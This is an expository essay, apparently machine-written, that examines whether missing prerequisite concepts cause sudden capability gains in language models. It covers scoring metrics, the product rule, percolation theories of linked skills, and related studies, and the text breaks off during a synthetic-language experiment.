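# Missing prerequisite concepts as a cause of sudden capability gains in language models

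## The hypothesis and what it assumes

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text. Bigger models with more training usually do better than smaller ones, and the improvement is usually gradual. But on some tasks, small models score about as well as guessing, larger ones score well, and few models score in between. A sudden gain is a sharp rise like this over a narrow range of model size, training data or training time. Much of the literature calls it "emergence". One proposed explanation is that the small models lack a concept the task depends on.

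Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of the primes in the list 4, 7, 9, 11, 15. The answer is 7 + 11 = 18. If the model adds reliably but has no concept of a prime, it might add the whole list and answer 46, or add the odd numbers and answer 42. It will be right only by luck, for instance when all the odd numbers in a list happen to be prime. A larger model that has the concept could go from a score near zero to roughly the accuracy of its addition, even if its arithmetic is no better than the smaller model's. Other tasks that involve primes, such as counting them or finding the next one, should become possible at about the same size, provided the model already has the other skills they require. This example is invented, not a documented case of a sudden gain.

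A concept here is a distinction or rule that a model can apply to new cases and use in further reasoning. Adding up the primes is a composite task because it has two simpler components, picking out the primes and adding them.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence: the small model lacks the concept, no model can do the task without it, and learning the concept causes the larger model's gain.

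The claim of absence is false if the small model can tell primes from other numbers but fails at something else, such as keeping a running total through a long list. The claim of necessity is false if a model can reach the answer without the concept. For example, a model that had memorised the 25 primes below 100 could get full marks on any test limited to that range without having a rule it could apply to 101.

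The causal claim can fail even where the other two hold. For example, models might have the concept from one billion parameters, but the score might stay flat until ten billion because smaller models cannot add long lists correctly. The missing concept would then explain why the smallest models failed, but gaining it would not explain the jump. The causal claim requires both that the larger model would have stayed near chance without the concept and that the small model's score would have jumped with it. The second condition is more demanding because the small model must already have every other component.

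### The parts of a language model

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. At each of many training steps, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. A formula then gives a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave the actual next word, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The average penalty is the training loss. "Scale" can mean the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training (the training compute), and the three often grow together.

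A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model part-way through training, so a series of checkpoints shows when an ability appeared. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and runs that differ only in seed can end with different abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. If a single large model has a concept that a single small one lacks, the difference may therefore be partly due to chance rather than size.

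A trained model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network consists of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. The numbers in these states are called activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information between positions, but only from earlier positions to later ones.

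Researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, to read a property such as whether a number is prime from a model's recorded activations. In patching, they overwrite activations or attention patterns with ones copied from another run or model to see what the copied ones cause. For example, a model that correctly adds up the primes in a list outputs 7 for the list 7, 4 and 0 for the list 9, 4. A researcher copies some of the activations at the position of the 7 into the run that contains the 9. If the output changes to 9, the copied activations carried the information that the number is prime, and the later computation used it. If the output changes to 7, they carried the number itself.

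### What a model lacks when it "lacks" a concept

In the simplest case, the network has no representation of primality. Whether 91 is prime follows from its digits, so any activations that identify 91 already contain, in a sense, the information that it equals 7 × 13. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the notion of representation in philosophy and several sciences, distinguishes between carrying information, carrying it in a usable format, and actually using it. For the hypothesis to hold in this case, the small model must lack a state that marks 91 as composite in a form that later layers could use. Merely carrying the information is too weak a standard, because any model that can read numbers would meet it.

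A model may also have such a state without using it in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found something close to this with negated statements of geographic fact, for example that a given city is not in a given country. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the models' own answers did not. On a scale where 0 means no separation, 4.54 means perfect separation and negative values mean that the order is reversed, OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54 without changing the number of parameters. A probe trained only on statements without negation had the wrong sign on the negated ones, as if it tracked whether city and country belong together and ignored the "not",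 which suggests that the base models had been doing the same. The arithmetical counterpart would be a model whose activations distinguish primes but whose answers depend on whether a number is odd.

These results compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they do not show that unused concepts cause sudden gains with size. The base versions of two other models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged the negated statements perfectly. The results also do not fully separate representing a concept from using it. When Laubrock patched the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states for the statement itself into the base model at one middle layer, the base model gained 82% of the improvement, which means that fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement as well as how it used it.

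Neuroscientists also had to learn to distinguish information that can be read from a system from information the system uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that category information is readable across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of it predicts how people categorise what they see. The paper recommends changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Some philosophers would include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of Harding's, under which a system represents something for a task only if it uses the information in doing that task. The same paper objects that this makes claims about representation less general. For the present hypothesis, it seems better to keep "representation" and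 "use" separate, because a model that has never formed a distinction and a model that has formed it but ignores it need different things to improve.

Finally, a model may have and use the concept but fail to show it under a particular prompt. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, the demanding test required the model to produce an answer freely, while the easier one let it choose between fixed options. In another, the demanding test asked a question about language, such as which sentence is more grammatical, while the easier one used the probabilities the model gave to the sentences. Scores were generally lower on the demanding tests, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The statistical test supported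 this pattern for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and in the Pythia family of models the gap mostly changed little with model size. Across ten checkpoints of a single model, abilities also appeared earlier in training with the easier format.

So a small model might fail to write "18" and still give 18 a higher probability than 46. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, through better prompts, examples or light further training. If it succeeds, the model did not lack the ability. The strict hypothesis concerns only concepts that the small model does not represent. If the model represents a concept but doesn't use it, the missing part is a connection. The score may still rise suddenly when the connection forms, but the first appearance of primality in the activations would give too early a date for the gain.

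### Needed to perform, or needed to learn

"Prerequisite" can mean two things. A model may need a concept to perform a task, or it may need the concept to learn the task in practice. The psychologist Robert Gagne, who analysed school subjects into hierarchies of skills, meant both. In a recorded lecture, he asks which skills a learner must already have for learning a new one to be possible, and he adds that these skills become part of the new one. For example, a child needs one-place addition and carrying to learn to add two-place numbers, and keeps using both skills when adding them.

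In neural networks, a concept can be necessary for learning a task but not for performing it, or necessary for performing it without having to be learned first. A network might learn to recognise primes by checking divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and end with a method that no longer relies on those checks. The checks would then have been necessary only for learning. Conversely, a model may need a component for every correct answer but learn it together with the composite task. Gagne allows that a bright student may likewise skip intervening skills and learn them along with the larger one.

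The clearest evidence for a prerequisite of learning comes from a toy problem called sparse parity, in which a network must determine whether the number of ones among a few hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on four such tasks of four bits each, together with a composite task that asks for the parity of all sixteen bits. With the simple tasks in the training mix, 27 of 40 seeds learned the composite task within two billion examples. With only the composite task, none of 40 did, although each training step contained the same number of composite examples. Since 27 networks learned the task, the networks were evidently capable of performing it, and those that failed lacked a practical way to learn it. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and leave open how strong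 the effect is on real tasks.

*Skill-it!*, a 2023 paper on choosing training data, uses a much weaker relation than necessity. It defines one skill as coming before another if a model trained on an even mixture of the two needs no more data to learn the later skill than a model trained on the later skill alone. Under this definition, the earlier skill must be helpful, or at least harmless, but need not be indispensable. So evidence that one skill speeds up learning another, or that models usually learn one before the other, does not establish that the first is necessary for the second.

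The two meanings also lead to different predictions. If the concept of primality is necessary for performance, removing it from a trained model should destroy the ability to add up primes. If it is necessary only for learning, removing it after training may do nothing, and the effect of lacking it will appear in training runs where the model never acquires it.

### Sudden gains and the word "emergence"

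The usual definition in this field comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Wei, Tay and colleagues inferred that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so at 68 billion.

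The rise may not have happened over as narrow a range as the description suggests. For three-digit addition alone, Berti and colleagues give accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the rise falls between the last two models, which differ thirteenfold in size, and the figures don't show what happened between them. Researchers also dispute whether the scoring of such tests creates some of the jumps. The threshold for a given task can also vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while Google's later PaLM, with 62 billion, was above it. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A missing concept would fit these results, since better data might supply it to a smaller model, but so would several other explanations.

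*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later proposed a threshold in training loss instead of model size. In this proposal, performance on an emergent ability stays at the level of guessing until the loss *L* falls below a threshold η, and from there is some function of *L*. With the amount of data fixed, loss falls with model size *N* roughly as *L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting *L* equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears, *N* = *N*₀(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α). The formula does not explain why there is a threshold, but a missing concept might. Wei and colleagues had found few compelling explanations. They proposed, among other work, studying a synthetic task made of several sub-tasks to see how each improves with scale and whether combining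 them produces the jump.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling an improvement emergent just because it is surprising or abrupt. They argue that emergence, in the study of complex systems, requires a system to reorganise so that a simpler description, using a few new variables, is enough to predict its behaviour. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which describes a fluid without tracking single molecules. They also give the example of a computer program that works only once its last part is in place. Its performance jumps when that part is added, but they do not count the jump as emergence.

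That program closely matches the missing-concept hypothesis. If a model can already add and follow the question, and learns primality last, its score should jump in the same way. By the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the jump would not be evidence of emergence, but learning primality might be, if the model replaced many separate facts about individual numbers with one compact distinction that it used across many tasks. Their objection is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but it means that evidence of emergence has to come from inside the network rather than from the score. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard, asking whether an identifiable internal mechanism explains each ability. They report that researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, while most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

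## How one weak part can make a whole-task score jump

A task score can jump when a skill the model already has becomes more reliable, even if no concept was missing. On a graph of the score, this often looks the same as the model learning a missing concept.

### Ten numbers to sort

Suppose a task has *k* steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then gets all *k* steps right with probability *p*^*k*. If only a perfect answer earns credit, *p*^*k* is also the expected score.

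For example, a model might have to sort ten numbers into primes and non-primes, and get a point only if it sorts all ten correctly.

| Chance of sorting one number correctly | Average number right out of ten | Chance of sorting all ten correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-number accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the model's errors but lifts the whole-list score only to 11%. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 49 points. An extra percentage point of per-number accuracy adds about a tenth of a point to the list score when accuracy is near 60%, but several points when accuracy is already high. The effect is stronger for longer lists. At 90% per number, a model sorts 73% of three-number lists perfectly, but only 4% of thirty-number lists.

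The rule assumes that errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. Suppose half the lists contain only small numbers, which the model always places correctly, and the other half contain only large numbers, which it places correctly 60% of the time. It places 80% of the numbers correctly overall, so the rule predicts a list score of 11%. Its actual score is about 50%, because it sorts all of the easy lists correctly and almost none of the hard ones. Errors can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. A model that misplaces exactly one number in every list places 90% of the numbers correctly but gets a list score of zero, while the rule predicts 35%.

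If a task has *k* steps and *p* is the average accuracy per step, the score for the whole task can lie anywhere from 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, up to *p*. For ten numbers at 95%, the range is 50% to 95%. If the list score is close to the score per number, the model tends to fail whole lists at a time, and the product rule explains little of how the list score changes.

### A part that is absent and then arrives

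In the task of adding up the primes in a list, let *c* be the probability that the model correctly picks out the primes, and *r* the probability that it does the rest correctly once it has them. Apart from lucky answers, its accuracy is *c* × *r*. If *r* is 0.9 and *c* goes from 0 to 1 between one model size and the next, accuracy rises from 0 to 90%.

With *r* fixed, the score is proportional to *c*. If *c* rose gradually from 0 to 1, the score would rise gradually too, so a sudden jump must come from how the model acquires the concept, not from the multiplication. *r* only determines the size of the jump.

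*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of explanations in which composite tasks have a "multiplicative" effect, meaning that a model can't do well on the whole task until it has acquired the abilities for its parts. Both cases above are multiplicative in this sense, but only the second involves a missing concept.

Partial credit can help tell them apart. If the ten-number task gives a point for each number, the scores in the table become 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and 9.9, and the jump disappears. For the sum of primes, a test could have the model list the primes and then add them, with a separate score for each part. If the model learns primality all at once, the score for listing primes still jumps.

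The size of the jump depends on how the task is scored. If picking out the primes were worth one mark in ten, learning the concept would add at most a tenth of the total, which is easy to miss. Giving credit for correct digits in the final sum would be worse, because a model can earn some of it without the concept. The primes in the list 7, 10, 11 add up to 18, but a model that ignores primality and adds everything answers 28 and still gets one of the two digits right.

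### The argument that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make the best-known case against sudden gains in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, while the models improve smoothly.

Their mathematical model assumes that the loss per token falls with model size *N* as (*N*₀/*N*)^α, the power law from the previous section without the constant term. A loss of ℓ on a token corresponds to a probability of exp(−ℓ) for the correct token, so that probability is *p* = exp(−(*N*₀/*N*)^α). If the answer has *k* tokens and all must be correct, accuracy is roughly *p*^*k*. Another measure, token edit distance, counts wrong, missing and surplus tokens. If we ignore missing and surplus tokens, its expected value is about *k*(1 − *p*), which is proportional to the error rate per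 token.

Suppose the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of getting one token right then rises from 45% to 67%, 82% and 90%, while the chance of getting five right in a row rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%.

The figures for three-digit addition in the previous section fit this account well. A curve of this form fitted to the scores of the smallest and largest models predicts about 10% for the middle one, which scored 8%. Three points are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable constants, but they give no reason to think that the largest model has anything that the middle one lacks entirely.

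Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after two worked examples in the prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the product rule predicts.

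Extra test questions matter because a short test can make a low score look like zero. A model that places each number correctly 60% of the time should get about 0.6% of ten-number lists entirely right. On a test of 100 lists, it will get none right more than half the time.

The paper assumes that token errors are independent and that the error rate is the same at every position. It acknowledges that neither assumption is strictly true, but the approximation still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

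Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden gains. In a hand-made list of these gains, over 92% appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Exact string match gives credit only if the whole output is right, so the product rule applies. Multiple-choice grade gives credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. This can create a jump even when there is only one step. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. The average score jumps if many questions cross that line at about the same model size, but rises gradually if they cross it at widely different sizes.

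For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice grade metric disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in networks trained to reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

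The image experiment shows that a metric alone can produce a jump. The BIG-Bench count is weaker evidence that metrics produced most of the reported jumps, because a model that lacks a concept also fails an exact-match test. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out sudden gains in language models' abilities. They discuss the possibility that larger networks succeed because they have learned every sub-skill a task requires, and say it deserves more study.

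### Which mistakes deserve partial credit?

Lubana and colleagues object that a continuous measure can ignore the structure of a task. In their example, 10 + 11 = 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit. If each digit is a token, token edit distance gives both answers the same score, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. Berti and colleagues give a more extreme example, 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has one wrong digit but is too small by 7,000.

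The objection is right that smoothness alone does not make a measure good. It is less clear that a test of addition should score answers by the size of the error. If someone adds column by column and slips only in the thousands column, counting digits records one mistake in four. Someone who estimates that the answer is "about 9,700" comes much closer without adding the columns at all. Which measure is better depends on the procedure under study. Testing for a suspected missing concept requires a measure on which a model can't improve without that concept, and neither digit counts nor numerical distance guarantees that.

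Berti and colleagues also question how Schaeffer and colleagues read their graphs. A rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest on a logarithmic axis, though most people would call it a large gain. A logarithmic axis is still the right choice for checking the product rule, because it shows whether small models make progress too slight to see on an ordinary axis. But the later rise can be important even if it looks modest on a logarithmic axis.

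### Thresholds under continuous measures

Du and colleagues tested this more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the paper that proposed a threshold in training loss. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints on twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then climbed gradually. Two of these four, MMLU and C-Eval, are multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. The other two are GSM8K, a set of math word problems in English, and its Chinese translation.

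For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, but the threshold remained. They then tried the Brier score, which did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement was not progress on the task. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned which answers fit which questions. The score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model spreads its probability more evenly, and only scores below 0.75 are better than uniform guessing.

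Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models is not evidence that they were learning the tasks.

A similar problem arises when researchers measure the probability of the correct answer without comparing it with the probabilities of the wrong ones. As a model learns that a question about a number calls for "prime" or "not prime", both replies become more likely, even if the model can't tell which is correct.

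These results show that changing the metric does not remove every threshold, but they give less support to the idea of a specific missing concept. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so Du and colleagues found a sudden start more than a sudden jump. All four sets also had roughly the same threshold, although they differ in language, subject and format. That would be a coincidence if each task depended on a different concept. A general prerequisite shared by all four would explain it better, as would Du and colleagues' suggestion that these tasks are harder than the other eight.

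Another apparent exception is French-to-English translation, which Berti and colleagues cite as a task that jumps under a partial-credit metric, the BLEU score. BLEU rewards matching runs of words, usually up to four in a row, so Schaeffer and colleagues classify it as a sharp metric. In their simulations, it drops steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly. A jump in BLEU can therefore occur even if a model improves smoothly on individual words.

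### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support both sides, partly because they measure different things. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve. But a benchmark averages over many kinds of question, and the models had different training data. If families of models reach a threshold at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did on arithmetic, the average over many families will rise gradually even if each family's score jumps.

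In another study that Berti and colleagues report, however, Gu and colleagues (2025) used controlled training runs that mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture. The change also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. The split between successful and failed seeds can also persist under a continuous measure.

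In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small Pythia models through training. Each task was to predict a single token, such as the next item in a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. The product rule can't explain this rise, because the model had only one token to get right.

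Some progress could still be hidden. A token's probability is the exponential of minus its loss, so a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand halves the loss but looks flat on a graph of probability. The jumps also occurred on single prompts during training, so they do not show that average scores jump from one model size to the next.

The general accounts of 2026 leave the question open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes sudden abilities as a feature of scaling but notes that the suddenness is contested, citing the argument about metrics. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats the metric as one of several possible causes, along with the formation of a new internal mechanism. Before accepting a jump as real, Zhao recommends switching to a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for internal changes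 that precede the jump. Metrics can no longer plausibly explain every sudden gain, but any particular jump in an exact-match score may still result from the product rule.

### Smooth curves and missing concepts

A smooth partial-credit curve is evidence against a missing concept only if the credit depends on that concept and the models are close enough in size for a step to show. If both conditions hold and the share of correctly sorted numbers rises steadily from 60% to 99%, no ability appeared suddenly, and a jump in the whole-list score needs no further cause. For lists of ten numbers, researchers can check this by raising the per-number accuracy to the tenth power and comparing the result with the actual list score. A large discrepancy would mean that errors are correlated or that something else changed.

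Even when the score rises smoothly, we can't tell from the curve what the model learned. A model would improve just as smoothly if it memorised which numbers are prime, one number at a time. It might instead learn a series of rules. Suppose a test draws numbers at random from 2 to 100, and the model begins by calling 2 and every odd number prime. It then learns to rule out larger multiples of 3, then of 5, then of 7.

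| Divisors the model checks | Numbers from 2 to 100 sorted correctly | Odd non-primes sorted correctly | Ten-number lists sorted perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0 of 25 | 5% |
| 2, 3 | 91% | 16 of 25 | 39% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 97% | 22 of 25 | 74% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 100% | 25 of 25 | 100% |

When the score per number is 75%, the model gets every odd non-prime wrong. Each later gain comes from a separate rule that it may have learned abruptly, even though the score looks like steady refinement of a skill the model had from the beginning. At 100%, the model would still call 121 prime, because 121 is 11 × 11 and it has no rule for multiples of 11. Neither the score per number nor the list score shows when, or whether, the model acquired a general concept of primality.

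Averaging can hide steps in the same way on a much larger scale. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the training loss into the losses on groups of similar examples. They found that the loss on individual groups often drops abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly. If a model learns a thousand small skills at different times, its total error will decline gradually even if it learns each skill suddenly.

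A jump that still appears under partial-credit scoring is better evidence that the model learned something new, but it does not show what the model learned. A model that suddenly starts to list the primes correctly may have learned primality, or it may have already known which numbers were prime and only now learned to write them as a list.

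## Models in which linked concepts produce a threshold

Several theories use the connections between concepts and skills to explain why a model would learn a concept all at once, which the product rule does not explain. A model may pick up facts and skills at a steady rate but gain little from them until enough are linked. In a random network, this change happens abruptly as links are added.

### Percolation

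Suppose links are added one at a time between random pairs of 1,000 points. Points that can reach each other along links form a cluster. The largest cluster usually has fewer than 50 points after 300 links, but about 580 after 750 links. Percolation theory is the study of such transitions.

The large cluster starts to form at about 500 links, when each point has one link on average (every link has two ends). Following links outward from any point shows why. Each new point leads on average to *c* further points, where *c* is the average number of links per point. If *c* is below 1, each round tends to find fewer new points than the last, and the search soon ends. If *c* is above 1, the search can keep growing until it covers a large part of the network.

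In a network of *n* points where each pair is linked with probability *p*, the average number of links per point, *c*, is about *pn*, so the threshold is *p* = 1/*n*. Above it, the share γ of points in the large cluster satisfies γ = 1 − exp(−*c*γ), where the exponential is the chance that none of a point's links leads into the cluster. The share is 18% for *c* = 1.1, 58% for *c* = 1.5 and 80% for *c* = 2. It rises continuously from zero, so its graph bends sharply at the threshold rather than jumping.

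Some networks have two kinds of points, with links only between points of different kinds. For example, a link might join a noun to an adjective if a model has seen them together. If there are *E* nouns and *K* adjectives, and each noun is linked to each adjective with probability *p*, then each noun has *pK* links on average and each adjective has *pE*. Going from a noun to its adjectives and on to other nouns therefore multiplies the number of nouns reached by about *p*²*EK*. The threshold is where this factor equals 1, at *p* = 1/√(*EK*), or √(*EK*) links on average in total. With 100 nouns and 400 adjectives, that is 200 links out of 40,000 possible pairs, an average of two links per noun and half a link per adjective. Four times as many adjectives would only double the threshold, to 400 links.

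### Skills that need other skills

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models*, apply percolation to a hierarchy of skills. In their theory, a model learns concepts from texts and builds skills out of them. The number of concepts it can learn is proportional to its number of parameters. A model acquires a skill only when it has all of the skill's prerequisites from the level below and has learned at least one concept associated with the skill.

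Recognising primes might require both the skill of dividing with a remainder and the concept of a number with no divisors except 1 and itself. A model that had learned only one of these would then be unable to recognise primes.

Two skills at the same level are linked if the model has the prerequisites of both and their concepts appear together often enough in the training texts. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C, so it can do any task whose skills all lie in one cluster of linked skills. If a level has *S* skills, a large cluster forms when the probability that two skills are linked passes 1/*S*. If this cluster contains a fraction γ of the level's skills, accuracy on a task that combines *m* skills from that level is at least γ^*m*, which is the product rule again.

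Prerequisites make the transition steeper. If each skill has σ prerequisites, a link between two skills requires 2σ of them. The theory counts a prerequisite as met if it belongs to the large cluster one level down, so the probability of a link contains the factor γ^(2σ), where γ is the value for that level. For example, if each skill has three prerequisites and would have four links on average if the model had them all, the average number of links is 4γ^6.

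| Lower-level skills in the large cluster | Average links per higher-level skill | Higher-level skills in the large cluster | Minimum accuracy on five-skill tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.71 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.05 | 9% | 0% |
| 85% | 1.51 | 59% | 7% |
| 90% | 2.13 | 83% | 39% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 94% | 72% |

As the lower level goes from 80% to 95%, the higher level goes from 9% to 94%. No single skill causes this rise, because a model could lack any one of the lower-level skills and most of the higher level would still connect. The small model fails because it lacks too many prerequisites, not because it lacks one particular concept. If it lacked only the ability to recognise primes, it would fail at the skills that build on primes and do well on the rest.

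How accuracy rises depends on the mix of skills in the test. It rises in one step if every question needs skills from the same level, but smoothly if the questions need skills from many neighbouring levels, because the steps average out. Accuracy plateaus when the levels fall into separate groups. In one of the paper's examples, two fifths of the questions need skills around level 20 of 100, two fifths around level 60 and one fifth around level 95, so accuracy should level off near 40% and again near 80%.

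Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may be followed by another jump, because in their theory a large enough model eventually reaches every level. A real score may also level off because the remaining questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Their curves come from assumed values, such as 1,000 skills per level, not from the scores of real models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) has since used a similar hierarchy to study the computation a model performs to produce an answer.

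### A theory that predicts gradual gains

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) also build complex skills out of simple ones, but they predict what they call "slow emergence". In their theory, each text requires a random set of *k* skills, and comprehension questions test the model's understanding of it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that need that skill, so competence can take any value from 0 to 1.

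The theory starts from the observed scaling laws rather than from a description of how a model learns. Under these laws, a tenfold increase in parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss, and the theory assumes that wrong answers fall in proportion. If a small model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, a model with ten times the parameters and data makes them on about 5%.

If the texts are grouped in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs, the same rate as the small model on single texts. Each pair of texts needs 2*k* random skills, or equivalently *k* random pairs of skills. Any guarantee the theory gives for the small model on single skills therefore holds for the larger model on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² groups of eight,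 far more than any training text could contain, so the model must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

These guarantees are minimums, so the theory doesn't rule out faster gains. The gains it guarantees are smooth because it assumes that errors follow a smooth scaling law, that a model can be partly competent at any skill, and that no skill has to be learned before another.

Changing how a model learns is enough to produce a threshold. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the network of texts and skills but assumes that a model learns a skill only from a text whose other skills it has already learned. At first, the model can learn only from texts with a single skill. Each skill it learns can make other texts usable, and with enough texts this sets off a chain reaction. If texts need three skills on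 average, errors drop sharply at about one training text per skill. If they need five on average, only about 3% of texts contain exactly one skill, and the drop comes at about 2.5 texts per skill. In a version with basic and specialised skills, the model needs enough texts of both kinds.

The crucial assumption is that learning one skill makes others learnable. The smooth overall loss of real models is consistent with this assumption, because that loss can hide many abrupt gains. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory can't predict how fast errors fall within one field, such as mathematics.

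### An experiment with an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues compared a percolation theory with networks they had trained. They begin with a stricter definition of emergence that has three conditions: performance must improve abruptly on a task that needs the ability, several tasks must improve abruptly at the same time, and the gains must coincide with the model learning a general regularity in the data. For example, simultaneous jumps in adding, counting and finding primes would qualify if they came when the model learned to recognise primes, but a jump in adding primes alone would not. The definition requires only a correlation, so an ability can meet it even if learning the regularity did not cause the gains.

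The researchers then invented a language with a grammar, which sets the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints, which determine which words can go together. In an English version, "tall telephone slowly walked to short building" would be grammatical but break the type constraints, because telephones are not tall and don't walk. The actual words were arbitrary symbols. The main version had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes with no overlap. Each noun appeared with a random 15% of the properties in its class. Some sentences described a noun, while others used a verb to relate a subject to an object.

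The networks were small transformers, the design behind most language models, with two blocks of layers. They trained on new sentences at every step, so they could not succeed by memorising whole examples. In 80% of the examples the task was to write any valid sentence, in 10% to put scrambled words in order, and in the other 10% to write a sentence containing given words.

After about 100 steps, the networks wrote mostly grammatical sentences and began to put more of the scrambled words in the right place. At around 1,000 steps, they went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to always doing so, and the loss on all three tasks dropped. Shortly afterwards, scores for unscrambling and for using given words rose suddenly, mostly on sentences that did not require knowing which descriptions fit which nouns. These results meet the definition, and the drop in loss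 means that a strict metric did not create the jumps.

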